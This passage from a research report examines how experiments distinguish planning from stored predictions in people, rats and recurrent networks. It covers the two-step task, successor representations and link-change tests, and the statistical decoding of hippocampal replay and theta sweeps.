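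They suggest also changing the transitions during the experiment, so that A sometimes leads mostly to green and sometimes mostly to blue. A reward on the blue screen then no longer always favours B. A planner only has to update its estimate of where A leads. A subject with stored rules would need a separate rule for each combination of good screen and transition pattern, which is harder to learn but still quite possible with only four combinations.

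### Planning that looks like habit

The model-free part of the human result is also in doubt. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2020) gave people more detailed instructions and found mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. Their new versions of the task used a story to explain the rare transitions. According to an earlier poster by the same researchers, *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?* (2018), 21 people played a version about magic carpets and 24 played one about spaceships.

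They argue that many participants in the usual version plan with a wrong model of the task. Akam and colleagues showed how this could happen by simulating a model-based agent that revises its beliefs about the transitions after every trial, with the latest transition dominating those beliefs. If A has just led to the blue screen and a reward, the agent expects A to lead to blue again, so it chooses A. It predicts and evaluates consequences like any planner, but its choices depend much more on the reward than on the interaction. Feher da Silva and Hare likewise showed in simulations that a planner with a wrong model can look like a mixture of planner and habit learner, and found evidence that many participants misunderstand the task.

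Dezfouli and Balleine proposed another way for planning to look like habit, which Morris and Cushman (2019) explain and test in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* People may choose a whole sequence at the start of a trial, such as "A, then the left option", and then carry it out regardless of which screen appears. If the sequence earns a reward, they are more likely to choose it again, so they repeat A even after a rare transition. This looks model-free, although they chose the sequence by evaluating where it leads.

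Morris and Cushman noticed that the explanation depends on a detail of the reward. In the original task, every trial ends either with money or without it, so a person can learn that a sequence tends to end in money without remembering the route. They used rewards from −5 to +5 instead, which makes it natural to think of each route as having its own destination. With this change, simulated agents that planned in sequences no longer looked model-free. People still looked model-free, and they also showed clear signs of choosing whole sequences.

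This is good evidence that action sequences cannot explain away all model-free behaviour in the task. It answers Feher da Silva and Hare less well, because people could misunderstand the new version too. The size of the model-free contribution in people therefore remains uncertain, and the 39% from 2011 is best read as describing choices under particular instructions, not the share of planning in the human mind.

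### Rats and the hippocampus

Miller, Botvinick and Brody adapted the task for rats in 2017. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* describes the procedure. A rat pokes its nose into one of two choice ports. One choice port makes a left outcome port available on 80% of trials and a right one on 20%, and the other does the reverse. The rat then pokes into the available outcome port. At any time, one outcome port gives water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and these probabilities swap at unpredictable intervals.

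The rats showed the model-based signature and little sign of model-free choice. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* reports that injecting muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons, into the dorsal hippocampus reduced the model-based influence on the rats' choices. Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex had the same effect. A brain scan can only show that activity in a region accompanies a strategy, whereas these experiments showed that silencing the region changes the behaviour.

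The intervention shows that the rats' strategy depends on the hippocampus, but it is weaker evidence about whether that strategy involves predicting what each port leads to. The rats had a great deal of practice on a task that closely resembles the simplified task of Akam and colleagues, and a latent-state rule is most likely to develop under these conditions. A rat that follows such a rule also has to keep track of where it recently found water, and silencing the hippocampus could plausibly disrupt that.

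### A network that passes

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, gave nearly the same task to an artificial recurrent network that received its current observation, last action and last reward as input. They trained the network with a model-free method, then froze its weights and tested it. Its choices showed the model-based signature in all eight training runs.

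The network learned only through changes in its activations, like the recurrent networks that Botvinick and colleagues describe. Its reward prediction errors (the differences between the reward it received and the reward it expected) closely followed those of a model-based algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were unrelated to those of a model-free one.

This shows that a network trained with a model-free method need not behave in a model-free way. Knowing how a network was trained is therefore not enough to conclude that it acts from stored action values. This matters for the networks later in this report, several of which were also trained with model-free methods.

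The network's behavior on the two-step task does not prove that it plans. Past trials influenced its choices over several steps, as they did in Miller's rats, and Wang and colleagues argue that this pattern rules out a model-free alternative. It does rule out the agent with four stored responses, whose choices depend only on the previous trial, but the influence of past trials also fades gradually in the latent-state agent. The prediction errors are not decisive either, because an agent that tracks which screen is currently good would also predict reward accurately.

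Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, trained recurrent networks on the task and compared their choices with several models. The model-based and latent-state models both fitted well overall, but only the latent-state model gave trial-by-trial choice probabilities consistent with the networks' own. With more training, the networks' internal activity matched the latent-state model more closely. The same explanation is probably correct for the networks of Wang and colleagues, because the training and task were very similar.

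A stricter version of the experiment could use the changing transitions that Akam and colleagues recommend and leave one of the four combinations of good screen and transition pattern out of training. Suppose the network learns that B is right when blue is good and the transitions are normal, and also when green is good and the transitions are swapped. It is then tested with blue good and the transitions swapped. A network that simply adds up the two learned associations will favour B even more strongly, whereas a planner will choose A. The network would need a few trials to detect the new combination, and its first choice after that would help distinguish the two strategies.

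### A task in which nobody seemed to plan

*Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions* (Holton, van Opheusden and colleagues, 2025) used the two-step task to study damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. Such damage often makes it hard for people to plan in daily life. The researchers tested 30 patients with damage there, 19 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 20 healthy people of similar age. They made the task easier to learn by having one option give a reward on 80% of trials and the other three on about 8%, and by changing the good option only every 32 trials.

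All three groups chose the better first option more often than chance, and the damage made no detectable difference. But the interaction was not significant even when the researchers pooled all the participants (p = 0.37), so by the usual standard the healthy people were not planning either.

They had nevertheless learned how the task worked. Every group responded more slowly after a rare transition, which suggests that the screen surprised them. Konovalov and Krajbich (2020), in *Mouse tracking reveals structure knowledge in the absence of model-based choice*, found a similar gap between what people know and how they choose. Planning requires knowing where an action leads, but people may not use that knowledge when they decide.

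The result was different when Holton and colleagues used four-in-a-row, a board game that rewards looking several moves ahead. Ten patients with ventromedial damage, eight patients with other damage and 30 healthy people each played 40 games against computer opponents. The patients with ventromedial damage had a median strength rating of −66, compared with 33.5 for the other patients and 27.5 for the healthy players. In a model fitted to their moves, they appeared to overlook important features of the board more often than both other groups and to search less deeply than the other patients. The difference in depth between them and the healthy players was not significant (p = 0.073).

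All but one of the patients who played the game had also done the two-step task, so the contrast is unlikely to come from testing different patients. Holton and colleagues suggest that their participants' age may have reduced model-based choice, or that the task gave them too little reason to plan. Other groups do show the signature of model-based choice. For example, *Goal-directed behavior and hippocampal activity predict real-life impact of drinking intentions* (2025) reports a strong interaction between reward and transition in people with alcohol use disorder. The games also require abilities that the two-step task does not, such as anticipating an opponent, and the patient groups were small. Still, the two-step result is not evidence that the patients' planning was intact. The healthy participants showed no planning in that task, so it could not reveal whether the damage had impaired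 planning.

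## Stored predictions that pass tests of planning

The two-step task changes the rewards but keeps the transitions fixed. The forecast agent can therefore pass it using its stored table of expected visits, without tracing any route when it chooses, just as it can pass outcome devaluation. To distinguish it from a planner, an experimenter has to change where actions lead and then test the agent before it has walked from the start through the changed part of the maze.

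### How the table works

The agent's table is the successor representation. Let s be the state the agent is in and s′ any state it might visit later. The table's entry for this pair is

M(s,s′) = P<sub>0</sub> + γP<sub>1</sub> + γ<sup>2</sup>P<sub>2</sub> + …

Here P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the agent will be in s′ after t more steps if it starts in s and follows its usual policy. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant visits count for less. If γ is 1, M(s,s′) is simply the expected number of visits. The value of a state is then

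V(s) = Σ M(s,s′) R(s′)

where R(s′) is the reward the agent expects on each visit to s′, and Σ means adding up the products over all states s′. To choose a move, the agent works out V for each neighbouring state and goes to the one with the highest value.

The agent can learn M from single steps, as Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, explain. After it moves from s to the next state n, it updates every entry in the row for s:

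M(s,s′) ← M(s,s′) + α[1(s′ = s) + γM(n,s′) − M(s,s′)]

Here α is the learning rate, and 1(s′ = s) equals 1 when s′ is s and 0 otherwise. The rule moves the visits expected from s toward the present visit plus the discounted visits expected from n. The agent uses its predictions for n to update those for s, without simulating any steps.

*Predictive representations* (Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a predictive model, which an agent can run forward to answer almost any question about the future, from a predictive representation, which stores the answers to some questions in advance. The successor representation is a predictive representation compiled from the transitions between states. It makes choices fast, but it no longer separately lists which state leads directly to which.

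### Swapping rewards and swapping links

Carvalho and colleagues show the weakness of such a table with an example from an experiment that Ida Momennejad and colleagues ran on people. State A1 leads through B1 to C1, which is worth 10. State A2 leads through B2 to C2, which is worth 1. Without discounting, the row for A1 contains one visit each to A1, B1 and C1, so V(A1) = 10. Likewise, V(A2) = 1, so the agent prefers A1.

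Suppose the agent now starts a few times from B1 and B2 and finds that the rewards have been swapped, so it changes R(C1) to 1 and R(C2) to 10. The table still correctly predicts that A1 leads to C1, so the agent works out V(A1) = 1 and V(A2) = 10 and switches to A2 at once.

Suppose instead that the rewards stay the same but B1 now leads to C2 and B2 to C1. The agent again learns this by starting from the B states, so it updates only their rows. The row for A1 still predicts a visit to C1, so the agent still wrongly prefers A1. Its values are also inconsistent now, because it correctly values B1 at 1 but values A1 at 10, although A1 leads only to B1.

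| Learner | After the rewards swap | After the links swap |
|---|---|---|
| Stored values | A1 = 10, A2 = 1; chooses A1, wrong | A1 = 10, A2 = 1; chooses A1, wrong |
| Successor representation | A1 = 1, A2 = 10; chooses A2, right | A1 = 10, A2 = 1; chooses A1, wrong |
| Planner | A1 = 1, A2 = 10; chooses A2, right | A1 = 1, A2 = 10; chooses A2, right |

The table's error soon disappears once the agent can start from A1 again. With a learning rate of 1, a single step from A1 to B1 copies the corrected predictions into the row for A1. With lower rates, the correction takes a few walks. An experimenter who allows practice runs from A1 before the test could therefore mistake the table for a planner.

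Latent learning experiments also change only the reward, by adding food to a maze that rats have already explored. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, simulated such experiments with neural networks that learn a successor representation. Their agents explored for 50 trials without reward and then had 50 trials with a reward at the goal. Agents whose exploration trials had ended at the future goal learned to reach it faster than agents that had explored at random, had been led to a wrong place or had not explored at all. Rats had shown a similar advantage in earlier experiments. The simulated agents replayed stored experiences to train their networks, but they chose each move from stored predictions. Neither latent learning nor its dependence on how an animal explored therefore requires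 search.

### Rebuilding the table

Russek and colleagues simulated the original table and two more flexible versions in small grid mazes. The original passed a latent learning test but failed a detour test, in which a barrier closed the shortest route to a reward after the agent had learned that route. They repeatedly put the agent next to the barrier so that it could learn that the passage was closed, and then returned it to the start. The agent still headed for the barrier, because the table's rows for the squares along the old route had not changed. No setting of the learning rate or other parameters allowed the original table to pass the detour test.

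One of the new versions stores the individual links and rebuilds M from them before each decision. Let T(s,s′) be the probability that the agent goes directly from s to s′ under its usual policy. The table is then

M = I + γT + γ<sup>2</sup>T<sup>2</sup> + γ<sup>3</sup>T<sup>3</sup> + …

where I stands for the present visit and each further power of T looks one step further ahead. A closed passage changes T, so the rebuilt table is correct along the whole route and the agent takes the detour.

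This agent can still miss a better reward, because T includes its old habits. Russek and colleagues trained it to go to one reward from two starting places, then put a larger reward in a corner that the learned routes led away from. They showed the agent this reward by starting it there. When they returned it to its usual start, it went to the smaller reward. The rebuilt table predicted almost no visits to the corner, so the larger reward hardly affected the values. They call this a policy revaluation test, because the new reward should change the agent's moves at later squares, and therefore its first move. A full planner passes, because it considers the best move at each later square instead of the usual one.

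The other version keeps a stored table and updates it between decisions by replaying remembered steps. At each replayed step, it assumes that the agent will next take the best action given the current rewards, not the one it took at the time. After 10,000 replayed steps, it passed the latent learning, detour and policy revaluation tests. With too little replay, it passed only the latent learning test, like the original table. Russek and colleagues suggest exposing such an agent by shortening the rest periods or filling them with a distracting task. Time pressure during the choice should have a larger effect on an agent that plans at the moment of choice.

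### What people do

In an experiment that Momennejad and colleagues published in 2017, 58 people watched two sequences of three pictures in each of 20 games. The sequences led to different rewards, as in the A, B and C example. The researchers then swapped either the rewards or the last links and showed people each sequence starting from the middle picture. Finally, people rated which of the two first pictures they preferred.

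People changed their preference after both kinds of swap, but significantly more when the rewards were swapped than when the links were. A planner that knows the new links should do equally well in both cases, while an agent that uses only a successor representation should not respond to the new links at all. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine planning with a successor representation. Responses were also slower after the links were swapped, which is consistent with people planning more in that case.

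A planner that learns about links more slowly than about rewards could produce the same gap. To check this, the researchers ran a second experiment in which people made choices in a small decision tree. They added a policy revaluation condition in which only a reward changed, so slow learning about links should not matter. Among the 88 people in the analysis, the odds of switching to the better first choice were about 2.2 times as high after an ordinary reward change as after a link change, and 1.9 times as high as after policy revaluation. This supports the successor representation over a planner that is slow to learn links.

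More than one mechanism could produce this result, and part of it did not recur in a larger study. Giallanza, Campbell and Cohen (2024), in *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, reproduced the main pattern with a neural network that stores individual experiences and retrieves those that resemble the present situation. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, tested 520 people, half of them high-risk drinkers, on a longer version of the task with ten states. The odds of switching to the better path were about 25 times as high after a reward change as after a link change. But people did about as well on policy revaluation as on ordinary reward changes, and an ordinary successor representation cannot explain that similarity.

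Musial and colleagues think people may have built a table that treats all paths as equally likely. Everyone had to take each of the four paths once at the beginning, which could have encouraged this. Such a table still predicts visits to places that a person later avoids, so it can pass policy revaluation while failing after a link change. It fitted people's choices slightly better than a planner that learns links slowly. People also responded faster after link changes than after reward changes, which is the opposite of what Momennejad and colleagues had found and is hard to explain by extra planning. However, the researchers came up with the table explanation after seeing the data, and they accept that they cannot rule out the slow planner. They suggest giving people more practice with the new links from the later states, which should improve the planner's performance but not the table's.

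Reaction times show more directly how people learn such predictions. Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025), in *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, reanalysed data from people who pressed keys in response to 1,500 pictures. The order of the pictures followed a random walk through a network of 15 states. The data covered three kinds of network, with 173, 185 and 177 participants. People press faster when they expect a picture, so their reaction times show what they predicted.

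The frequency of recent pictures was the best single predictor of reaction times, but adding a successor representation improved the fit in all three groups. People seemed to learn it mainly through eligibility traces, which are fading records of recently visited states. If someone sees A, then B, then C, the trace of A lets them connect A with C immediately, whereas the update rule given earlier would require a second visit to A. People responded about 30 milliseconds faster in sequences where they could have learned the connection from a trace. Kahn and colleagues found no sign that people rebuilt the table from single links, but nobody had to choose a route in this task, so people might still rebuild it when they plan.

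Eligibility traces make the order of events in a link-change test more important, because they let one complete walk from the start update the predictions stored for early states. They do not help if the subject meets the new link only on walks that begin beside it, because the subject has not recently visited the start.

### A network with stored distances

The same problem arises with a network trained in one maze with the cheese in many different places. Its weights might store the walking distance between every pair of squares, which for 100 squares is 4,950 numbers. The network could then always move to the neighbouring square closest to the cheese. It might find cheese on a square that was never a goal in training, if it had learned the distances to that square by passing through it. Success with a new goal square is therefore evidence against a separate stored policy for each goal,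 but not against stored distances.

Adding a wall while the network's weights are frozen distinguishes stored predictions from planning. Suppose the cheese is 6 steps away if the network turns left at a junction and 8 if it turns right, and a new wall near the cheese makes the left route 14 steps long. On its first turn at the junction, a network that relies on stored distances will still go left, while a planner that registers the wall will go right.

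If the network sees only nearby squares, the experimenter can place it beside the wall, let it see that the way is closed, and move it back to the junction. The experimenter should reset the activations before showing the wall but not afterward, because a later reset would erase what the network has just seen. The network should not walk from the junction to the wall before the test, because that walk could correct its predictions. The experimenter can also vary the number of idle steps between the network seeing the wall and learning where the cheese is. If more idle steps lead to better first turns, the network may be updating general predictions in advance.

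A network that receives a map of a new maze each time cannot rely on stored distances for that maze, so if it uses distances, it has to compute them from the map. Russek and colleagues point out that a recurrent network could rebuild a successor representation by spreading activation, with one unit for each state and connections that match the links between states. Each time step adds one more term of the sum for M. A later section discusses the same issue in transformers that compute which points in a graph are reachable.

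Whether this counts as search depends on what the network compares. Spreading activity through the links only predicts where the agent will go. If the network then uses the current rewards to score the predictions for each available move and picks the best move, it is planning, but it searches only over the first move, because the predictions are based on a fixed policy for all later moves. Calculating shortest distances at decision time is a search over routes, even if the network never represents one complete route at a time. The network compares alternative continuations at every square, because the distance from a square is 1 plus the smallest distance from any of its open neighbours.

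An experimenter can separate these cases by placing rewards so that an average over possible moves gives the wrong answer. Suppose a left turn leads to a room with four exits, with a newly placed reward of 10 behind one and nothing behind the others, and a right turn leads to a single reward of 4. The agent can collect only one reward. A network that relies on a table treating all exits as equally likely gets a value of 2.5 for left and 4 for right, so it turns right, even if it has just rebuilt the table from an accurate map. A network that compares the exits before the first turn goes left.

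## Reading future paths from brain activity

A correct first turn suggests that an animal compared the routes ahead of it, and that comparison would have to take place in its brain. Neuroscientists have looked for it in the hippocampus, which rats and people need to navigate flexibly. Some hippocampal cells fire in an order that traces a route the animal is not walking then, and many researchers think these routes are plans. However, researchers reconstruct these routes statistically, and their choices in the analysis can add or remove them.

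### Place cells, theta sequences and replay

A place cell fires mostly when the animal is in one part of its surroundings, called the cell's place field. As a rat runs down a track, it passes through one field after another, and the cells fire in the same order.

Place cells also fire in much faster sequences. While a rat moves, the electrical activity of its hippocampus rises and falls about 6 to 12 times a second, a pattern called the theta rhythm. Within each cycle, firing passes from cells whose fields lie at or behind the rat to cells whose fields lie ahead of it. This is called a theta sequence, or theta sweep.

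When the rat stops to eat or rest, the theta rhythm fades and sharp-wave ripples appear. *The Role of Hippocampal Replay in Memory and Planning* (Ólafsdóttir, Bush and Barry, 2018) describes these as bursts of 140 to 250 oscillations per second that last 40 to 120 milliseconds. Many place cells fire during a ripple, often in an order that traces a path. This sequence, called replay, runs about 20 times faster than the rat walked. The name is a little misleading, because replay can also run backward or trace a path in a different enclosure.

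### From spikes to a path

To read a path, researchers first model how each cell fires at each position while the animal runs. They then use the model in reverse when the animal stands still. Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, divided the floor of an arena into 2 cm squares and measured each cell's average firing rate in each square. Let f<sub>i</sub>(x) be the rate of cell i at position x, and n<sub>i</sub> the number of spikes (single firings) from that cell in a window of τ seconds. The probability that the spikes represent position x is then

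P(x | spikes) = C × f<sub>1</sub>(x)<sup>n₁</sup> × f<sub>2</sub>(x)<sup>n₂</sup> × … × e<sup>−τ[f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …]</sup>

where C makes the probabilities of all positions add up to 1. The formula assumes that the cells fire independently, that their spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, and that every position is equally likely in advance.

Suppose cell 1 fires 20 times a second in the left arm of a maze and twice a second in the right arm, and cell 2 does the reverse. If cell 1 fires once in a 20-millisecond window and cell 2 does not fire, the left arm is 10 times as probable as the right (20/2), so its probability is about 91%. If both cells fire once, each arm has a probability of 50%. That could mean the brain represents both arms, or only that two spikes are too little evidence to tell which arm it represents.

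Because the probabilities always add up to 1, even random spikes yield a most probable position, so researchers need rules for what counts as a path. Pfeiffer and Foster picked out moments when the rat was nearly still and the cells' total firing rose more than three standard deviations above its mean. They decoded 20-millisecond windows, moving forward 5 milliseconds at a time, and kept the longest run in which the most probable position never jumped 20 cm or more between windows. They discarded runs with fewer than ten steps or less than 40 cm from start to end. The remaining 2,028 events lasted 104 milliseconds on average. Many other studies fit a straight line to the decoded positions, which assumes the path runs at constant speed.

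Researchers scramble the data many times and check how often the scrambled versions look as much like a path as the real data do. Pfeiffer and Foster scrambled each event 5,000 times in each of two ways, and in every case fewer than 2% of the scrambled versions met their criteria.

### How the analysis can create or hide a path

These methods are hard to check because nobody knows independently what a resting rat's brain is replaying. *Evaluating hippocampal replay without a ground truth* (Takigawa, Huelin Gorriz and colleagues, 2024) examined several ways of scrambling the data, called shuffles, each of which tests for a different kind of coincidence.

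| Shuffle | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cell identity | Which place field belongs to which cell | The timing of the spikes |
| Place field shift | Where each cell's field lies on the track | The timing of the spikes |
| Spike train shift | When the cells fire relative to one another | Each cell's place field |
| Time bin permutation | The order of the decoded positions | The decoded positions themselves |

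If a few cells with neighbouring fields fire throughout a pause, the decoded position stays in one spot. A flat line fits this very well, and much better than it fits the same spikes after a place field shift has scattered the fields, so the event could pass as a path even though the position never changes. Permuting the time bins would expose the mistake, because the line fits a constant position equally well in any order. *Methodological Caveats in the Detection of Coordinated Replay*, which examines claims that place cells and another type of spatial cell replay paths together, found that adding a shuffle in time did the most to reduce spurious results.

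A shuffle test can also be too easy to pass. Ólafsdóttir and colleagues warn against reassigning single spikes from one cell to several others, because this treats a cell's spikes as more independent than they are. They suggest accepting only events that pass several kinds of shuffle.

Even requiring events to pass two shuffle tests can let through more false paths than expected. Takigawa and colleagues recorded five rats on two tracks and scrambled the cells' identities, so that any path they then found would be false. They counted an event as a path only if it scored higher than 95% of its shuffled versions under both a place field shift and a time bin permutation. In the running sessions, 7.5% of the scrambled events still passed, and in the rest afterward 8.7% did, compared with the nominal 5%. They also found that scrambling the data to estimate the false positive rate gives too low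 a figure if it is done along the same dimension, time or place, as the shuffle used for detection.

*A hidden Markov model for decoding and the analysis of replay* (Box, Jones and Whiteley, 2016) avoids shuffles by using the probabilities of all the paths the spikes might represent. But the model learns which positions tend to follow one another from recordings of the rat running, so it has its own assumptions about what a path looks like.

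Many studies look for replay only during ripples, which they detect using thresholds that have ranged from two to seven standard deviations above baseline. *Replay without sharp wave ripples in a spatial memory task* (Widloski and Foster, 2025) reports that replay also occurs without ripples, and that ripples tend to occur when the replayed path crosses particular regions of the arena. A study that selects events by their ripples will therefore miss some paths and overrepresent those regions.

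The assumption of smooth paths is a particular problem when looking for search. If a rat's brain represented a left exit for 30 milliseconds and then jumped to a right exit for another 30, Pfeiffer and Foster's rules would cut the event at the jump and discard both halves as too short. Their time windows also overlap by three quarters, so the decoded position changes gradually even when the spikes are random. The cell identity shuffle accounts for this because the scrambled data have the same overlap.

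### Sweeps at a junction

In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish recorded brain activity in rats running a maze with several successive T-junctions. Rats sometimes stop at a junction and look one way and then the other before they choose. Psychologists call this vicarious trial and error, because Edward Tolman believed the animal was trying out each option in its head. During these pauses, the position Johnson and Redish decoded from the brain activity left the rat's actual location and moved along the arms ahead toward the feeders. A blog post on the study, *Neural Ensembles in CA3 Transiently Encode Paths Forward of the Animal* (2008), describes an example in which the sweep is clearest from 120 to 280 milliseconds.

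*The hippocampus and exploration* reports that these sweeps became more frequent early in training and then rarer as the rats learned what to expect from a simple choice. They did not become rarer in a version of the task where the outcome was harder to predict. The pausing follows a similar course. Tolman described it as absent at first, frequent while performance improves, and gone once performance levels off. *The neural substrates of deliberative decision making* (Bett, Allison and colleagues, 2012) reports that rats with an intact hippocampus paused more before they had found a reward than on repeated trials afterward.

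We would expect this if planning gives way to habit with practice. But it doesn't show that the sweeps determine the rat's choice. Edwin Guthrie objected early on that Tolman's theory left the rat "buried in thought" at the junction, without explaining how it ever moves.

### Paths to a remembered goal

Pfeiffer and Foster's arena was 2 metres square and had 36 wells in the floor. Four rats alternated between searching for chocolate milk in an unpredictable well and returning to a Home well, whose location changed each day. For the first 19 trials of a day, each return started from a different well, so the rat had no practised route. The researchers recorded 103 to 250 place cells at once.

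When a rat was away from Home, its replay ended at the Home well more often than at any other well. The replayed paths also matched the route the rat was about to take better than the one it had just taken. This was true in the first 19 trials and when the rat then went somewhere other than Home. The direction the rat was facing did not explain the match.

Replay could match a rat's next route partly because both avoid retracing its steps. In *The time course and organization of hippocampal replay*, Mallory, Widloski and Foster (2025) found that after a rat stops, its replay tends to avoid the path it has just taken. A rat that seldom turns straight back will also leave by a different path, so its replay and its next route would resemble each other even if neither influenced the other. But avoidance cannot easily explain why the replayed paths ended at a well that moved every day, so those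 endpoints are the stronger evidence that the replay reflected the goal.

In an open arena the best route is nearly a straight line, so the rats hardly needed to work out a path. Widloski and Foster (2022), in *Flexible rerouting of hippocampal replay sequences around changing barriers*, made the problem harder by putting see-through barriers in six of 12 possible places. Each session used a new Home well and a new one of the 924 possible arrangements. The researchers scored how well the replayed paths ran alongside nearby barriers instead of through them, then calculated the same score for the other 923 arrangements. The paths fitted the actual arrangement better than at least 95% of the others in 27 of the 31 sessions with barriers, compared with about two expected by chance.

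The selection of events could have produced this result. Rats never run through a barrier, so there is less information about how cells fire close to one, and a decoded path that crosses it might break up and not be counted as replay. Only 5.7% of the candidate events were counted. Widloski and Foster therefore also analyzed all the candidate events, measuring the typical delay between one position appearing and another. The delays were longer when a barrier stood between the two positions, which makes it unlikely that the selection created the effect.

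The experiment resembles the link-change tests from the previous section, but it does not rule out stored predictions as those tests do. The rats walked around the new barriers during the session, so a successor representation could have been updated from that experience. *A model of hippocampal replay driven by experience and environmental structure* presents a model whose replay also does not cross new barriers. The model uses a stored representation of the layout that is updated when the barriers move.

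### Sweeps toward the goal

In most mazes a rat faces and walks toward its goal, so a sweep toward the goal could just be a sweep straight ahead. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Hippocampal theta sweeps indicate goal direction during navigation*, separated the two directions with the Honeycomb maze, a set of platforms that can be raised. A rat waits on one platform for about ten seconds, then two neighbouring platforms rise and it steps onto one. The rat often has to take an indirect route to the unmarked goal.

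Across 137,651 theta sweeps in five rats, the direction of the sweeps followed the goal most closely, then the rat's movement, then the direction of its head. When a rat moved away from the goal, the sweeps tended to run backward relative to its movement. In four rats tested after the goal had moved, the sweeps followed the new goal more closely than the old one.

Yu and colleagues also compared theta sweeps in the last five seconds before correct and incorrect choices. The sweeps pointed more consistently at the goal before correct choices, even after they controlled for the rat's distance from the goal. They conclude that theta sweeps are a basis for planning during navigation.

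This is good evidence that the hippocampus represents where the goal is while the rat is choosing. It is weaker evidence that the sweeps are candidate routes, because the rat did not yet know which two platforms would rise, and the direction of a sweep did not predict which way the rat would then move. The team's model reproduces the sweeps when it is given the direction of the goal, so the sweeps could reflect the result of a calculation that happens somewhere else.

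### Several steps at the same time

The decoding formula assumes that the brain represents one position at a time. If cells for two distant places fire together, the position it computes as most probable can be a point between them that neither group represents. This makes the formula unsuited to decoding a plan whose steps are all active at once.

The model by Donnarumma and colleagues shows what such a plan could look like. It simulates an experiment in which monkeys used a joystick to move a cursor through a small maze. While a monkey prepared to move, separate neurons in its lateral prefrontal cortex represented the first, second and third movements at the same time. One neuron might respond to "left" as the second movement and another to "left" as the third.

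In the model, 60 simulated neurons represent five possible actions (the four directions and staying put) at each of three steps. In one maze, the correct plan is up, left, left. Initially, up and down compete for the first step while left and right compete for the second, and the winners then stay active together. Movements blocked by a wall fade immediately, while most of the losing options become slightly more active before fading.

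To detect options that a brain or an artificial network considered but did not choose, researchers would need a separate decoder for each future step and measurements taken before the plan is settled.

### Why a path to the goal is not a comparison

The recordings from rats strongly support the first part of the claim, that the system represents the future. They also show that the represented future changes when the goal or the barriers move. This is necessary but not sufficient for the fifth part, because that part is about the animal's choices.

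Evidence for the second part, that the system considers alternatives, comes mainly from rats approaching junctions. Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found that place cells could alternate between representing two upcoming paths at 8 cycles a second. Nautilus' *In brain waves scientists see neurons juggle possible futures* reports that the left path appeared in one theta cycle and the right path in the next, though the alternation was not always perfect. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation grew stronger as the rats neared the junction but did not seem to control which way they went. The rats' brains therefore represented both options, but regular alternation could be the same whichever option was better.

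A path that leads to the goal is even weaker evidence that a system compared paths, because the system can produce one without representing a worse path. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a model in which a memory of the goal guides activity across a map of place cells. The model stores no routes, but this activity traces new ones over familiar ground. Decoding it would reveal a path from the rat to the goal, much like those in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena, but no rejected alternative.

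Evidence for the third part, that the system evaluates its options, would require an experiment that changes the value of one path but not the other. For example, researchers could let a rat eat its fill of the food at the end of the left arm, then record its brain activity at the junction before it moves. If the activity still represented both arms but the left one now faded sooner, and the reverse happened when the rat was full of the food on the right, the value of the outcome would be affecting which path stays active longer. Showing that this path also determines which way the rat turns would require an intervention, and the role of replay in choice is still disputed.

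## Whether hippocampal replay guides the next choice

Carey and colleagues ran an experiment much like this one in 2019. They put food in one arm of a T-shaped maze and water in the other, and made rats hungry on some days and thirsty on others. According to *Hippocampal replay reflects specific past experiences rather than a plan* (Gillespie, Astudillo Maya and colleagues, 2021), replay favoured the arm the rat did not prefer, and the content of replay on a given trial did not predict which arm the rat then chose.

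If replay simply showed the route a rat had settled on, it should have favoured the better arm. The result does not rule out planning, because a rat might replay the worse arm to reject it. But replay may also have little to do with the next choice, and neuroscientists have proposed two other functions for it.

### Three accounts of what replay does

On the planning account, the brain replays possible routes so that it can evaluate them and choose. The content of replay must therefore influence the choice that immediately follows, but it can lead the animal either toward the replayed place or away from it. Gillespie and colleagues cite a study in which rats replayed a place where they had received shocks and then avoided it. *Remembering rewarding futures* proposes one version of the account, in which the hippocampal area CA1 favours replays that lead to reward, and these help the animal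 find the best route from wherever it starts.

According to the storage account, replay maintains and links memories of places for later use. This should matter most for places the animal has not visited lately, because new learning could otherwise overwrite those memories. If so, there is no particular reason to expect the replayed path to match the next choice. Supporters point out that rats replay shortcuts they have never taken and places they can see but not reach. In one experiment, rats replayed an efficient route well before they began to use it reliably.

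On the third account, replay updates the stored values of actions. Antonov and Dayan (2025), in *Exploring replay*, trace this idea to DYNA, a reinforcement learning method in which an agent works through possible steps while it is idle. This produces a model-free policy that the agent can later follow quickly, without recalling anything. Updating during sleep is therefore background planning. If the animal updates its values at the junction, just before it turns, and the update decides the turn, it is planning. The same mechanism could do both, so an experimenter has to establish when the replay that affected the choice took place.

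### Gain times need

Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, worked out which remembered steps an animal would benefit most from replaying. In their theory, replaying a step updates the value of one action in one state. The benefit is the extra reward the animal can then expect, starting from where it is now, and it is the product of two quantities:

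priority of a replayed step = gain × need

Gain is how much the update improves the animal's choice in that state. Need is how often the animal can expect to visit that state, with later visits counting less, as in a successor representation.

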